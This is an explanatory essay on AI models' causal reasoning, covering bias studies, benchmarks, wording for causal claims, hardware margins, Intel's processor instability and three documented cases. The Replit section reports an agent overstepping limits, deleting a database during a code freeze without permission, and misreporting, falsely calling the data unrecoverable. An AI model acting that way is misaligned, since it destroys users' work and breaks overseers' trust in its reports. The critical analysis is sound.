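*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 sets of medical records in which the contingency was zero, meaning that patients recovered at the same rate with or without the treatment. Each set listed between 20 and 100 patients and stated whether each one took the treatment and recovered. The models had to rate the treatment from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective), replying only with a number, and the right answer was always 0. Over ten runs of each set, the ratings averaged 75.7 for GPT-4o-mini, 40.5 for Claude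 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini never answered 0, while Gemini did so about a fifth of the time.

The models rated invented medicines for invented diseases no lower than real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever. Background knowledge about a real drug may lead a model to rate it above 0, but it doesn't explain the result for invented ones.

The design may still have pushed the ratings up. The scale described 50 as "quite effective", and the models couldn't write out the counts before answering. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may also avoid the ends of a scale, and the right answer here was at one end. One list in the paper opens with 13 patients who took the medicine and recovered, but over the whole list, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would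 have done better on the same lists.

All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on current ones. GPT-5.2's high ratings in the closest later test, by Mai and colleagues, suggest that newer models may still infer connections too readily. But that test used stories without counts, so it can't show how well a newer model would compare two failure rates.

### Harder statistical problems

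Du and colleagues tested ten models in May 2025 on a wider range of mistakes, including confounding, selective records and confusing cause with effect. Their benchmark has 15 kinds of problem, with five datasets for each and five versions of the question. The easiest version names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, and the hardest gives no hints. GPT-4o graded the answers against a list of points a good analysis should cover. Three statistics students graded 150 of the same answers, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11 percent of the maximum score.

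The best model, o4-mini, earned 40.7 percent of the available points when it answered directly and 43.0 percent when it could write and run code. Without code, its score fell from 60.7 percent on the easiest questions to 17.8 percent on the hardest. These scores don't measure how often the conclusions were right, because a model could lose points for reaching a true conclusion without discussing confounders. The hardest questions never mentioned confounders, and people asking why a computer crashes rarely do either, so the low scores on those questions are the most relevant here.

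In a smaller experiment, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink's effects on health and changed only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time, so it was right only when the data showed a benefit. An assistant might make the same mistake with a setting called "overclocking", which sounds likely to crash a computer.

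Newer models may be harder to mislead with names. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that large recent models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same causal judgments when the content of a problem changed, while the judgments of smaller and older models varied much more. Step-by-step reasoning often made the judgments more stable. The problems were laboratory puzzles, though, and the paper warns that models that follow rules so strictly may do badly in real, uncertain situations.

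High scores on causal puzzles also call for some caution. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined CLadder, a widely used program that generates yes-or-no questions about causes and probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model they tested, answered 93.5 percent correctly with reasoning switched on. But a simple statistical classifier that used only surface features, such as certain phrases and the first few numbers, got 87 percent. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of what causes what, which a proper solution requires, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

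On CounterBench, a similar set of questions from other researchers, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 52.1 percent, where guessing would give 50. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies in their training data. This is plausible, but the CounterBench scores are oddly uniform. Every commercial model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, which could also result from a problem with the questions or the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore reason about causes better than its CounterBench score suggests.

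### Matching the wording to the evidence

Writers can avoid most of these mistakes by choosing words that claim no more than the evidence supports. Verbs such as "triggered", "led to" and "contributed to" sound milder than "caused", but they still imply that changing one thing would have affected the other. "Linked to" is worse in a way, because it can mean anything from a coincidence to a cause.

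The owner of the desktop knows that the crashes fit unstable memory, but has no record of how often the computer crashes with the profile off. The owner can therefore say that the crashes are "consistent with" unstable memory. With the invented figures from the previous section, the crashes raised the probability of unstable memory, but only to 25 percent. Given those figures, the owner could also call the crashes "evidence for" unstable memory, but could not say they were "probably caused by" it.

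The list below runs roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Wording | Evidence it requires |
| --- | --- |
| The profile change **occurred before** the crashes. | Reliable dates for both, and no crashes before the change |
| The crashes **are consistent with** unstable memory. | Knowledge that unstable memory can produce such crashes, even if other faults can too |
| The crashes **are more frequent with** the profile on. | Crash rates with the profile on and off, from enough sessions to make luck an unlikely explanation |
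| The crashes **are evidence for** unstable memory. | Grounds for thinking that such crashes are more likely with unstable memory than without it |
| The crashes **are probably caused by** unstable memory. | A comparison with the other possible faults, including how common each one is, that leaves unstable memory more likely than not |
| The profile **contributed to** the crashes. | A change in the crash rate when only the profile changes, or a comparison that rules out confounders, plus signs that something else also played a part |
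| The profile **caused** the crashes. | The same test or comparison, with a difference large enough that few of the crashes would have happened anyway |
| The profile **was the root cause** of the crashes. | All the evidence for "caused", plus an account of how the profile produced the crashes and a check that no earlier fault lay behind it |

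## What does it mean to call a system marginally stable, and how can the claim be tested?

The assistant told the owner of the crashing desktop that the computer's memory was "marginally stable". Engineers use this phrase and "marginal" in two precise senses, but in everyday talk about computers, both terms often mean only that something fails now and then.

### Marginal stability in control theory

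Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how systems such as thermostats and autopilots respond to disturbances. After a push, a stable system settles back to rest, an unstable one moves further and further away, and a marginally stable one does neither.

The exact definition applies to linear systems whose properties don't change over time. A system is linear if its response to two pushes together is the sum of its responses to each one alone. Engineers can use a set of numbers called poles, which may be complex, to describe how such a system moves after a push. Each pole s contributes a term that varies with time t as e^(st). The term dies away if the real part of s is negative, grows if it is positive, and stays constant or oscillates forever if it is zero.

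A linear system is marginally stable if no pole has a positive real part, at least one has a real part of zero, and every such pole is simple, meaning it occurs only once. The last condition matters because a repeated pole adds a term multiplied by time, so the response can grow without limit. A puck on frictionless ice has a repeated pole at zero, so after a single tap it slides forever.

The standard example is a weight on a spring with no friction. If x is the weight's distance from its resting point and ω is its natural frequency, the weight obeys

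x″ + ω²x = 0

The system's poles are iω and −iω. Both are simple and have a real part of zero, so after a push the weight swings forever, never further than on the first swing. Any friction would give both poles a negative real part and make the system stable, which is why real systems are rarely exactly marginally stable.

Now suppose a motor pushes the weight in time with its natural frequency, with a force (per unit of mass) that never exceeds F:

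x″ + ω²x = F cos ωt

If the weight starts at rest, the solution is

x = (F ÷ 2ω) × t × sin ωt

The force stays bounded, but the factor t makes the swings grow without limit, which is called resonance. At any other frequency the swings would stay bounded.

In this example, the same push always produces the same motion, so the theory doesn't cover a computer that crashes in one session out of ten. To call the computer marginally stable in this sense, somebody would need to write equations for it and find their poles. That is possible for some parts, such as the feedback circuits that regulate the processor's voltage, but nobody does it for a whole computer running a game.

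### Marginal hardware

Hardware engineers call a part marginal when it has little timing, voltage or temperature range to spare. Memory running at 6400 million transfers per second has about 156 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for each transfer. If the signals on a motherboard need 150 picoseconds to settle, the margin is 6 picoseconds, and a slight dip in voltage or a few extra degrees could use it up. Slowing the memory to 6000 million transfers per second gives each transfer about 167 picoseconds, which nearly triples the margin. superfoodkale made this change after finding that the motherboard did not officially support the higher speed with 64 gigabytes of memory.

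A voltage margin is also a subtraction. It is the voltage that a circuit receives minus the lowest voltage at which the circuit works.

The assistant's diagnosis makes sense only as a claim about this kind of margin, but its only evidence was that the computer sometimes crashes. In casual use, "marginally stable" means no more than that. The technical phrase makes it sound as if somebody measured a margin or solved an equation, and readers who learned the term in an engineering course may be especially likely to believe this.

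A part can also fail intermittently without being marginal. In March 2026, Svelto, an engineer at Mozilla, reported that about 25,000 of the roughly 470,000 crash reports Mozilla received in one week from its Firefox browser showed signs of a flipped bit, a single 0 or 1 that had changed in memory. Svelto thinks the detection method misses at least half of such cases, so hardware faults may cause up to 10 percent of Firefox's crashes. Many of the affected computers have just one bad bit of memory, and they crash only when something important, such as an instruction, is stored there. If that bit is permanently stuck, the crashes will be intermittent, but slowing the memory down won't stop them.

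### Why the loose claim survives every result

If "marginally stable" means only "fails sometimes", any result is consistent with it. A crash can be explained by a thin margin, and a session without crashes by a margin that was just large enough. Raising the memory voltage doesn't test the claim either, because one can say that the memory needed more voltage if the crashes stop, and that it needs even more if they continue.

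Probability theory doesn't allow both results of a test to support the same claim. With M for unstable memory:

P(M) = P(M | crash) × P(crash) + P(M | no crash) × P(no crash)

Before a test, the probability that a system is marginally stable is the average of its probabilities after a crash and after a clean session, weighted by how likely each result is. If a crash would raise the probability, a clean session has to lower it. The drop can be small, as it would be after a short memory test that marginal memory often passes, but it cannot be zero.

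### Varying the margin

A claim about a margin can be tested once it includes a prediction. Failures should become more frequent as the clock speed or temperature rises, and they should almost disappear when the margin is widened.

In this invented example, the voltage supplied to the memory dips now and then during every gaming session. The worst dip in each session follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 millivolts and a standard deviation of 10 millivolts. The computer crashes if that dip is larger than the voltage margin.

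| Voltage margin | Sessions that crash |
| --- | --- |
| 43 millivolts | 76% |
| 53 millivolts | 38% |
| 63 millivolts | 10% |
| 73 millivolts | 1% |
| 83 millivolts | 0.05% |

The crash rate always moves in the same direction, but not by equal amounts. A computer that crashes in one session in ten is on a steep part of this curve, where adding 10 millivolts would stop nearly all the crashes and removing 10 millivolts would make the computer almost unusable. Real curves have other shapes, but if the owner lowers the memory speed in several steps and the crash rate stays at one in ten, a thin memory margin is probably not the cause.

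Widening the margin is safer than narrowing it. Narrowing it produces failures faster, but Svelto warns that the worst flipped bits are those in data being written to the drive, where the damage becomes permanent. Anyone who narrows the margin should have a backup.

*His AI Said 'Swap the PSU.' He Said 'One More Test.'* (Otero Jiménez) describes a claim of marginal stability that failed such a test. A home computer reset whenever it ran a certain language model on its graphics card, and an AI agent blamed the hardware and recommended work on the power supply. If the power supply had been too weak, lighter loads should have been safer. But the card ran heavy calculations at 284 watts for more than six minutes without trouble, and the computer still reset when the card was limited to 100 watts. The resets happened only when the model was split between the card and the computer's main memory.

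The account ends with two possible causes, a driver bug or "a marginal, almost resonant power-delivery transient". "Resonant" is a term from control theory, and nobody had measured a resonance. But Otero Jiménez says the cause is still open and proposes running the same load with the older driver, which could help tell the two causes apart.

If the crashes stop at a lower memory speed, the memory modules may still be sound. One reader who replied to Svelto had four identical modules that failed memory tests at their overclocked speed and passed slightly below it. The same bit failed however the reader rearranged the modules. Svelto answered that the fault was probably in the memory controller or the wiring to the slots, so new modules would probably not have helped.

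A software bug can also look like a thin margin. Some bugs appear only when two parts of a program finish in an unusual order, and changing the clock speed can make that order more or less common. Swapping hardware components and restoring the old setting can help rule out such alternatives.

### How many clean sessions are enough?

Suppose the owner changes a setting and then plays ten sessions without a crash. If the change did nothing and the computer still crashes in one session in ten, each session has a 0.9 probability of being crash-free. A useless change would therefore appear to work about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

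To bring that below 5 percent, the owner needs n sessions such that

0.9ⁿ < 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9, or about 28.4, so the owner needs 29 clean sessions. The rarer the crash, the longer the wait:

| Crash rate before the change | Chance of ten clean sessions if the change did nothing | Clean sessions needed to bring that chance below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 5 |
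| 1 in 5 | 11% | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 299 |

The probability that the change was useless also depends on how plausible the cure was to begin with, so it is not the same as the 5 percent. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the memory is at fault, and that switching off the overclocking profile would cure the problem completely if it is and do nothing if it isn't. Ten clean sessions raise the probability of a cure to about 49 percent, and 29 raise it to about 88 percent.

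These figures also assume that the owner knows the old crash rate. If "one in ten" comes from three crashes in 30 sessions, the true rate could be a good deal lower, and clean sessions would then be less surprising. Suppose 29 clean sessions follow the change. If the change did nothing, the three crashes could have fallen anywhere among the 59 sessions, and the chance that all of them fell in the first 30 is

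(30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (59 × 58 × 57) ≈ 0.12

By this stricter calculation, the owner would need 50 clean sessions to get below 5 percent. Timing adds to the problem, because people tend to change a setting after an unusually bad week, when the next week would probably have been better anyway.

Even a long clean run doesn't prove that the crash rate is zero. To find out which rates it leaves open, call the crash rate p and look for the value at which n clean sessions would have a probability of just 5 percent:

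(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if n runs produce no failures, the upper 95 percent confidence limit for the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. After ten sessions without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as 30 percent (the exact limit is 26 percent). After 30 sessions, it could be as high as 10 percent (the exact limit is 9.5 percent). It takes about 300 sessions to bring the limit down to 1 percent.

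The rule assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to fail, which may not be true of gaming sessions. Suppose the computer crashes in every session on hot days and never on other days, one day in ten is hot, and the owner plays three sessions a day. The crash rate is still one in ten, but 30 sessions now cover only ten days, so they are in effect ten runs. The chance of no crashes in those 30 sessions is 35 percent, compared with 4 percent if the sessions were independent.

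The computer that Otero Jiménez describes later handled 2,272 requests without a reset, with the whole model on the graphics card. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the chance of a reset at about 0.13 percent per request. However, the requests came close together on one machine, so that limit is less reliable for a warmer room or a newer driver.

The owner can shorten the wait by finding conditions in which the crash is more common. If a more demanding game crashes the computer half the time, five sessions without a crash are as informative as about 33 of the original kind, provided both crashes have the same cause. *Hardware Tester*, a help page from FACEIT, a company that runs online gaming competitions, similarly recommends checking a repair with Prime95, a demanding stress test, instead of the company's own lighter tool.

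### Intel's unstable processors

The faulty Intel processors that RAD Game Tools investigated had a real margin problem. Intel acknowledged the crash reports in February 2024, changed its explanation several times, and announced a root cause in September.

In April, Intel wrote to its motherboard partners that the crashes "may be related to out of specification operating conditions" (Bonshor and Smith, 2024, *In Light of Stability Concerns, Intel Issues Request to Motherboards Vendors*). Many boards switched off safeguards against long periods of high voltage and speed, and some of the processors Intel had examined needed a higher minimum voltage than before. Intel said it had not yet found the root cause.

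Part of Intel's case was that most reports came from people whose boards allowed overclocking. That is weak evidence, because buyers of the fastest processors tend to choose such boards and would have made most of the reports anyway. Bonshor and Smith had measured one board letting a Core i9-14900K draw up to 415 watts, well above Intel's limit of 253. This confirmed that boards exceeded the limits, but it didn't show that the excess power caused the crashes.

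Board makers responded with a setting named "Intel Baseline Profile". According to Bonshor (2024) in *Intel Issues Official Statement Regarding 14th and 13th Gen Instability*, Intel objected in May that this was not the same as its recommended "Intel Default Settings". An owner who tried the baseline profile and still had crashes had therefore not tested Intel's recommendation.

By June, Intel had upgraded high voltage caused by board settings to "a confirmed contributing factor". It had also found a bug in its own microcode, the low-level software that runs inside the processor, but said the bug was not the root cause.

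In July, after Intel had analysed processors that customers had returned, Hannaford (2024) wrote in *July 2024 Update on Instability Reports on Intel Core 13th and 14th* that high voltage was causing the instability in some processors, and that Intel's microcode was causing it by requesting the wrong voltages. The post promised a patch for "the root cause of exposure to elevated voltages", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the root cause of the crashes. In August, Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* addressed whether high voltage was the root cause and called it only "a contributor".

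That month Intel also described how the margin shrank. Repeated periods of high voltage gradually raised the minimum voltage that the processor needed, so a processor could leave the factory with enough margin and lose it through use. The August patch limited voltage requests above 1.55 volts to protect processors that had not yet shown symptoms.

The September post by Hannaford traced the aging to the clock circuit. As this circuit aged, it changed the clock's duty cycle, the share of each tick for which the signal is on. Intel now listed four ways the damage could occur: board settings, the bug it had found by June, the voltage requests it had found by July, and code that raised the voltage while the processor was idle or nearly so. The April explanation had centred on heat and sustained high speeds, and gave no reason to suspect that a nearly idle computer was at risk. In 2025 Intel released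 a further patch, this one for computers that ran for days with little to do. Hannaford said in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Vmin Shift Instabilty Update* that the patch did not change the root cause.

These are Intel's statements about its own product. Intel stood to benefit from its early explanation, which pointed to other companies' settings, though it told AnandTech that it wasn't blaming them. But its explanation became more specific as it examined more processors, and later included faults in its own code. RAD Game Tools' notice *Oodle Data Compression and IO* (2024) changed in a similar way. It first attributed the problem to a combination of board settings, high clock rates and high power use, and in August it reported a confirmed hardware problem, or possibly several.

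Some outside evidence fits a shrinking margin. In July 2025, PC Gamer reported that Svelto could tell from these processors' Firefox crash reports which European countries were having a heat wave. The article quoted no crash counts, and people may use their computers differently in hot weather, so a comparison with other processors in the same countries would be stronger evidence. In an unverified comment under Hannaford's September post, an owner says that games that had crashed before reaching their menus ran for two weeks without trouble after the owner switched off Turbo Boost, the feature that raises the processor's speed when it can. The owner says the crashes returned within minutes after installing the newest microcode and going back to the default settings.

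That doesn't prove the new microcode was useless, because it was meant to prevent aging and could not undo it. FACEIT advises owners of already damaged processors to return them or, failing that, to lower the speed multiplier from 55 to 54 or 53. This lowers the speed by 2 to 4 percent and restores some margin. A failed repair is compatible with the diagnosis here, but if the diagnosis is right, running the processor more slowly should still help.

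A thin margin can also look like a software bug. *zlib-rs in Firefox* (de Vries, 2026) describes crashes in a data-compression library that its developers could not reproduce on their own computers. On the affected Intel processors, one instruction that stores a byte in memory occasionally stored the neighbouring byte instead. The developers rewrote a few lines to avoid that instruction, and Mozilla shipped the workaround in May 2026. Someone who knew only that a software change had stopped the crashes would probably have blamed the old software.

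### When "marginal" is the right diagnosis

Calling a system marginal is justified when someone can name the quantity that is in short supply and has seen the failure rate change with it. Owners rarely have the equipment to measure timing or voltage margins, but they can count crashes at several memory speeds. If the crash rate falls at each lower speed, and the crashes eventually stop for long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, the owner can reasonably call the memory system marginal at its original speed. The diagnosis should state that speed because the same parts may be reliable at a lower one.

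"Marginal" can be a sensible guess before such a test, particularly for a computer running outside its makers' specifications. An assistant that offers this guess should say how long to count crashes with the overclocking profile off. If the computer had been crashing in one session in ten, about 30 sessions without a crash with it off would make the profile the probable cause.

Even a well-supported diagnosis of a thin margin may leave the underlying fault unknown. Some of the same Intel processors had a separate manufacturing defect, in which metal connections inside the chip oxidised. According to Intel, the two problems produce similar symptoms, and there is no practical way to tell them apart on a customer's computer. An engineer trying to prevent the next failure would need to know which it was, though it hardly matters to the owner, since the remedy for either is a replacement.

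## What do documented cases look like?

The crashing desktop is an invented example, but engineers and users have published real cases in which an AI model explained a failure and people later learned more about what had happened. The three below all involve Anthropic's Claude models, so they can't show whether other models do better. Somebody also thought each one worth publishing, so they show where an explanation can go wrong but not how often it does.

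### A lost cache that looked like heavy traffic

Alex Palcuie, one of the engineers who keep Claude running at Anthropic, uses Claude to help investigate when something breaks. In his March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he describes a kind of outage he has seen many times.

The outage involves a store of intermediate results called the KV cache. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which don't change as the text grows. The server saves them in the cache, so it processes the user's prompt only once, in a step called prefill, and then one new token at a time. Without the cache, the server would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token, and writing 1,000 tokens would take about half a million token computations.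 The saved results can take up gigabytes and are easy to lose. A server that loses them has to prefill the same prompts again, which takes computing power that nobody had set aside.

The number of requests on Palcuie's graphs roughly doubles when errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time he asked Claude about one of these graphs, Claude said that request volume had increased, that this was a capacity problem, and that he should add servers. In fact, the cache had failed and the servers were redoing old work. The doubled line is "filter requests" in the talk's transcript, probably a mishearing of "prefill requests". If so, the line could double without users sending anything new.

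Claude was partly right, because the servers were short of capacity. But it treated the extra work as the original cause, when the loss of the cache had created that work. Adding servers might have stopped the errors and seemed to confirm the diagnosis, but whatever destroyed the cache would still be there.

Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He says a note in the instruction file Claude reads before starting work fixes this one situation, but Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations". He gives no counts, and the 99 is a figure of speech. But he works for the company that sells Claude, so he has little reason to exaggerate its failures. He adds that engineers fight the same tendency every day, and that a new colleague would immediately believe the capacity story.

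Claude did much better on New Year's Eve, when more and more requests to Claude Opus 4.5 were failing with internal server errors. Claude already had Palcuie's description of how a request travels through the system, and another file describing where the company keeps its data. Claude pulled the last hour of errors and traced them to a bug in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude opened some of the failing requests and found that the bug appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images.

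Claude then looked up the senders. About 200 accounts had all begun sending 22 images at roughly the same time that night. They belonged to a batch of about 4,000 accounts with the same email provider and the same address pattern, and the other 3,800 had been unused since 28 December. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the server errors, because this was fraud. He says he would otherwise have reported a bug in the image code and not alerted the team that handles account abuse. The fraudulent requests had triggered a real bug, though, and somebody still had to fix it.

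This time, each finding led Claude to look up something that could have contradicted its theory. For instance, the 22-image requests might have come from long-standing customers with nothing in common. With the lost cache, Claude seems to have explained the graph without checking whether users were sending more. That may be because Palcuie asked it only about the graph, so Claude might have found the lost cache if it had searched the records. Palcuie thinks language models are better than any person at gathering evidence during an outage, but that nobody can trust them to work out what caused it. He sees the same haste when Claude drafts postmortems, where it tends to settle on a single root cause, so his team tells it to mark any passage it is unsure of.

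### The decline of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, complained on its public issue tracker that people could no longer trust it with complex engineering. She wrote that the decline had started in February, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Her complaint came with an analysis of 6,852 session files, which benvanik (2026) also published as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote the analysis from logs that benvanik had collected.

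The logs show that Claude Code read 6.6 files for every edit it made from 30 January to 12 February, but only 2.0 by mid-March. The share of its edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6 percent to a third, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often.

Models like Claude write out reasoning, or "thinking", before they answer, and in March Anthropic began to hide this text. Claude wrote in its report that the hiding "correlates precisely" with the drop in quality, and pointed out that someone had independently reported the drop on 8 March, the day the share of hidden thinking passed half. It also estimated that the thinking had become about 67 percent shorter by late February, and argued that hiding it later kept users from noticing the change.

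The report's own figures show that the timing did not establish the cause here. Hiding of the thinking began on 5 March and was complete by 12 March, but reads per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. The estimated length of the thinking was about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 once all of it was hidden, so it did not shrink as the hiding spread. Claude compared several other measures before and after 8 March, but if quality had been falling since February, the later period would look worse whatever dividing date it chose.

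Some of the other evidence is weak too. benvanik used a script that detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and made Claude Code keep working. The script was triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reported this increase. But benvanik added each phrase after a particular incident, and Claude's report calls the script unnecessary in the good period. The script probably didn't exist then. If so, the zero count isn't evidence that the phrases were absent unless somebody also searched the old logs for them.

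The work had also changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system. In early March the user ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, so the kind of work is a confounder, like the demanding games in the invented record of the desktop's crashes. Claude's report acknowledges the expansion but still attributes a further 8- to 16-fold rise in requests to the decline. Even the total rise of 80-fold is doubtful, because the February log is probably incomplete. It contains 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, and a prompt normally takes at least one request.

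Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the thinking was "a UI-only change" that didn't affect the thinking itself. He suggested that Claude had found no thinking in the stored transcripts and hadn't realised that it still took place. That could have misled Claude about March, but it can't explain the shorter thinking in February, when the transcripts still contained all of it.

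For February, Cherny pointed to two other changes. Opus 4.6, which he said launched on 9 February, introduced adaptive thinking, a feature in which the model sets how long it thinks. The other change lowered the default effort setting to medium, but he dated it to 3 March.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* followed on 23 April and named three causes. The first was the lower effort setting, which the company dated to 4 March. The second was a bug introduced on 26 March. Claude Code was supposed to discard its old thinking once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept doing so at every later turn and lost the record of why it had chosen its approach. The third was an instruction added on 16 April to keep answers short, which lowered results on one internal test by 3 percent.

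The dates rule out several of these explanations. In the table, "yes" means only that the timing fits.

| Proposed cause | In effect | Could it explain the drop in February? | Could it explain worse work in March? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden thinking | From 5 March | No | Only if hiding the text affected the work, which Anthropic denies |
| Adaptive thinking | From 9 February | Yes | Yes |
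| Lower default effort | 3 or 4 March to 7 April | No | Yes |
| Bug that discarded old thinking | 26 March to 10 April | No | Only in the last days of the month |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | No | No |
| More sessions and projects at once | From early March | No | Yes |

The logs end on 1 April, so the instruction of 16 April can't explain anything in Claude's report. None of Anthropic's three causes can explain the drop recorded in February. Adaptive thinking was introduced early enough to explain it, but Anthropic doesn't list it as a cause. It also arrived together with a new model, so the dates can't separate their effects.

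Further evidence about adaptive thinking conflicts. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's running commentary on the affair, reports that Cherny later examined sessions that were already using high effort. It quotes him as finding that Claude had invented facts on turns where it did no thinking, while turns with deep thinking were correct. He said that his team was investigating, but the company's account of 23 April doesn't mention this possible explanation. One user who replied to bcherny after switching adaptive thinking off reported a huge improvement, but another reported results as poor as before. The cause of the February drop therefore remains unsettled.

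The decline was real. Willison (2026), an independent developer, concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Claude's broader claim, that complex work needs long thinking, was also fairly well supported. Anthropic agrees that longer thinking generally gives better output, and two of the three causes it identified reduced either how much Claude thought or how much of its earlier thinking it could still consult.

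Anthropic is an interested party, though, and outsiders can't check most of what it says about its own systems. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses to their complaints. A software consultant told LeadDev that Anthropic's explanation came roughly seven weeks after the first change. In its favour, the company admitted to one bad decision and to a bug that its reviewers and automated tests missed. It also disclosed that when it later ran its review tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6, the model behind many of the complaints, did not.

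Anthropic says a change in how it displays thinking suppressed the March bug in most command-line sessions, which made the bug harder to find. If this was the same change that Cherny claimed hid the thinking and affected only the display, it also altered the program's behavior, although in this instance it helped.

People also reasoned badly about these events. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a user who got better results with a script that countered five of the model's bad habits at once. The article concludes that this "validates the postmortem's diagnosis" of the instruction to keep answers short. But because the script countered all five habits, the improvement doesn't show which of them did the harm. *Thinking Depth Regression* had to revise its explanations after Anthropic published the postmortem, and conceded that its measurements had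 held up better than the causal explanations based on them.

### A deleted database that was recoverable

Replit is an online service whose agent builds software from instructions in plain language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an app when he found that the app's database was empty. It had held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a code freeze, when the agent had been told not to change anything.

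Hackaday (2025) reports that the agent first wrote that "something happened" to clear the data since Lemkin's last login. It then admitted to running a database command without permission. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent as saying it did this "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data.

Replit's claim that the database could not be rolled back was false. Lemkin wrote on 19 July that Replit had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that "the rollback did work" (The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025)). Accounts differ on the method. Fortune wrote that he recovered the data manually, while heise online wrote that a backup was available. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already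 described a rollback that would undo database changes. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said users could restore a whole project with one click.

The agent had presented an untested guess as a fact. Reading the guide or trying the rollback would have exposed the error. The answer would have been right on many other systems, where undoing code changes leaves the database as it is, so the agent may have repeated what is usually true. Hackaday then reported that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost. If Lemkin had believed this too, he would have lost data that could still be recovered. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

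The panic explanation also has a problem with the order of events. If the command emptied the database, seeing an empty database can't have prompted the command, unless the database had already looked empty for some other reason. The Stack noted that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so readers can't tell which happened.

### Why models are unreliable about their own failures

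A model answers a question about its own conduct as it answers any other question, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. The agent may therefore not have known why it had run the command, though Lemkin might reasonably have expected it to. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanation of its answer is unlikely to reflect real introspection, because the explanation is generated without information about how the model reached the answer.

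A model can still report what is in its records. The Replit agent could name the command it had run if the command appeared in its transcript, but a transcript cannot show whether the agent panicked. Similarly, Claude could count reads and edits in the Claude Code logs. In a closing note to that report, it wrote, "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not", although the rest of the report explains at length how shallow thinking made it careless.

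The cause of a failure is often outside the model. Replit's backups and the bug that discarded Claude's thinking were both in the software around a model. VICE describes a simpler case: the social network X suspended the account of its own chatbot, Grok. When users asked why, Grok said that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide and that the official reason was hate speech. Elon Musk, who controls X, called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason. Musk isn't neutral, but a chatbot can't reliably explain why its account was suspended unless it receives that information.

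Models may have some access to their own workings. The KV cache holds keys and values from earlier computation, which a later answer could in principle draw on. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this by inserting the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and asking it about its own state. The best models succeeded in about 20 percent of trials under the most favourable conditions, according to *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026).

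Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether models have access to their own internal workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to use information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. In another study, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that this kind of self-access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

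A frank and detailed confession isn't a sign of self-knowledge either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how six leading models misjudged writers' ages and explained their mistakes, over 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, with "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114, but the bias also affected it most. The Replit agent's admission of "a catastrophic failure on my part" is no better evidence that it knew what had gone wrong.

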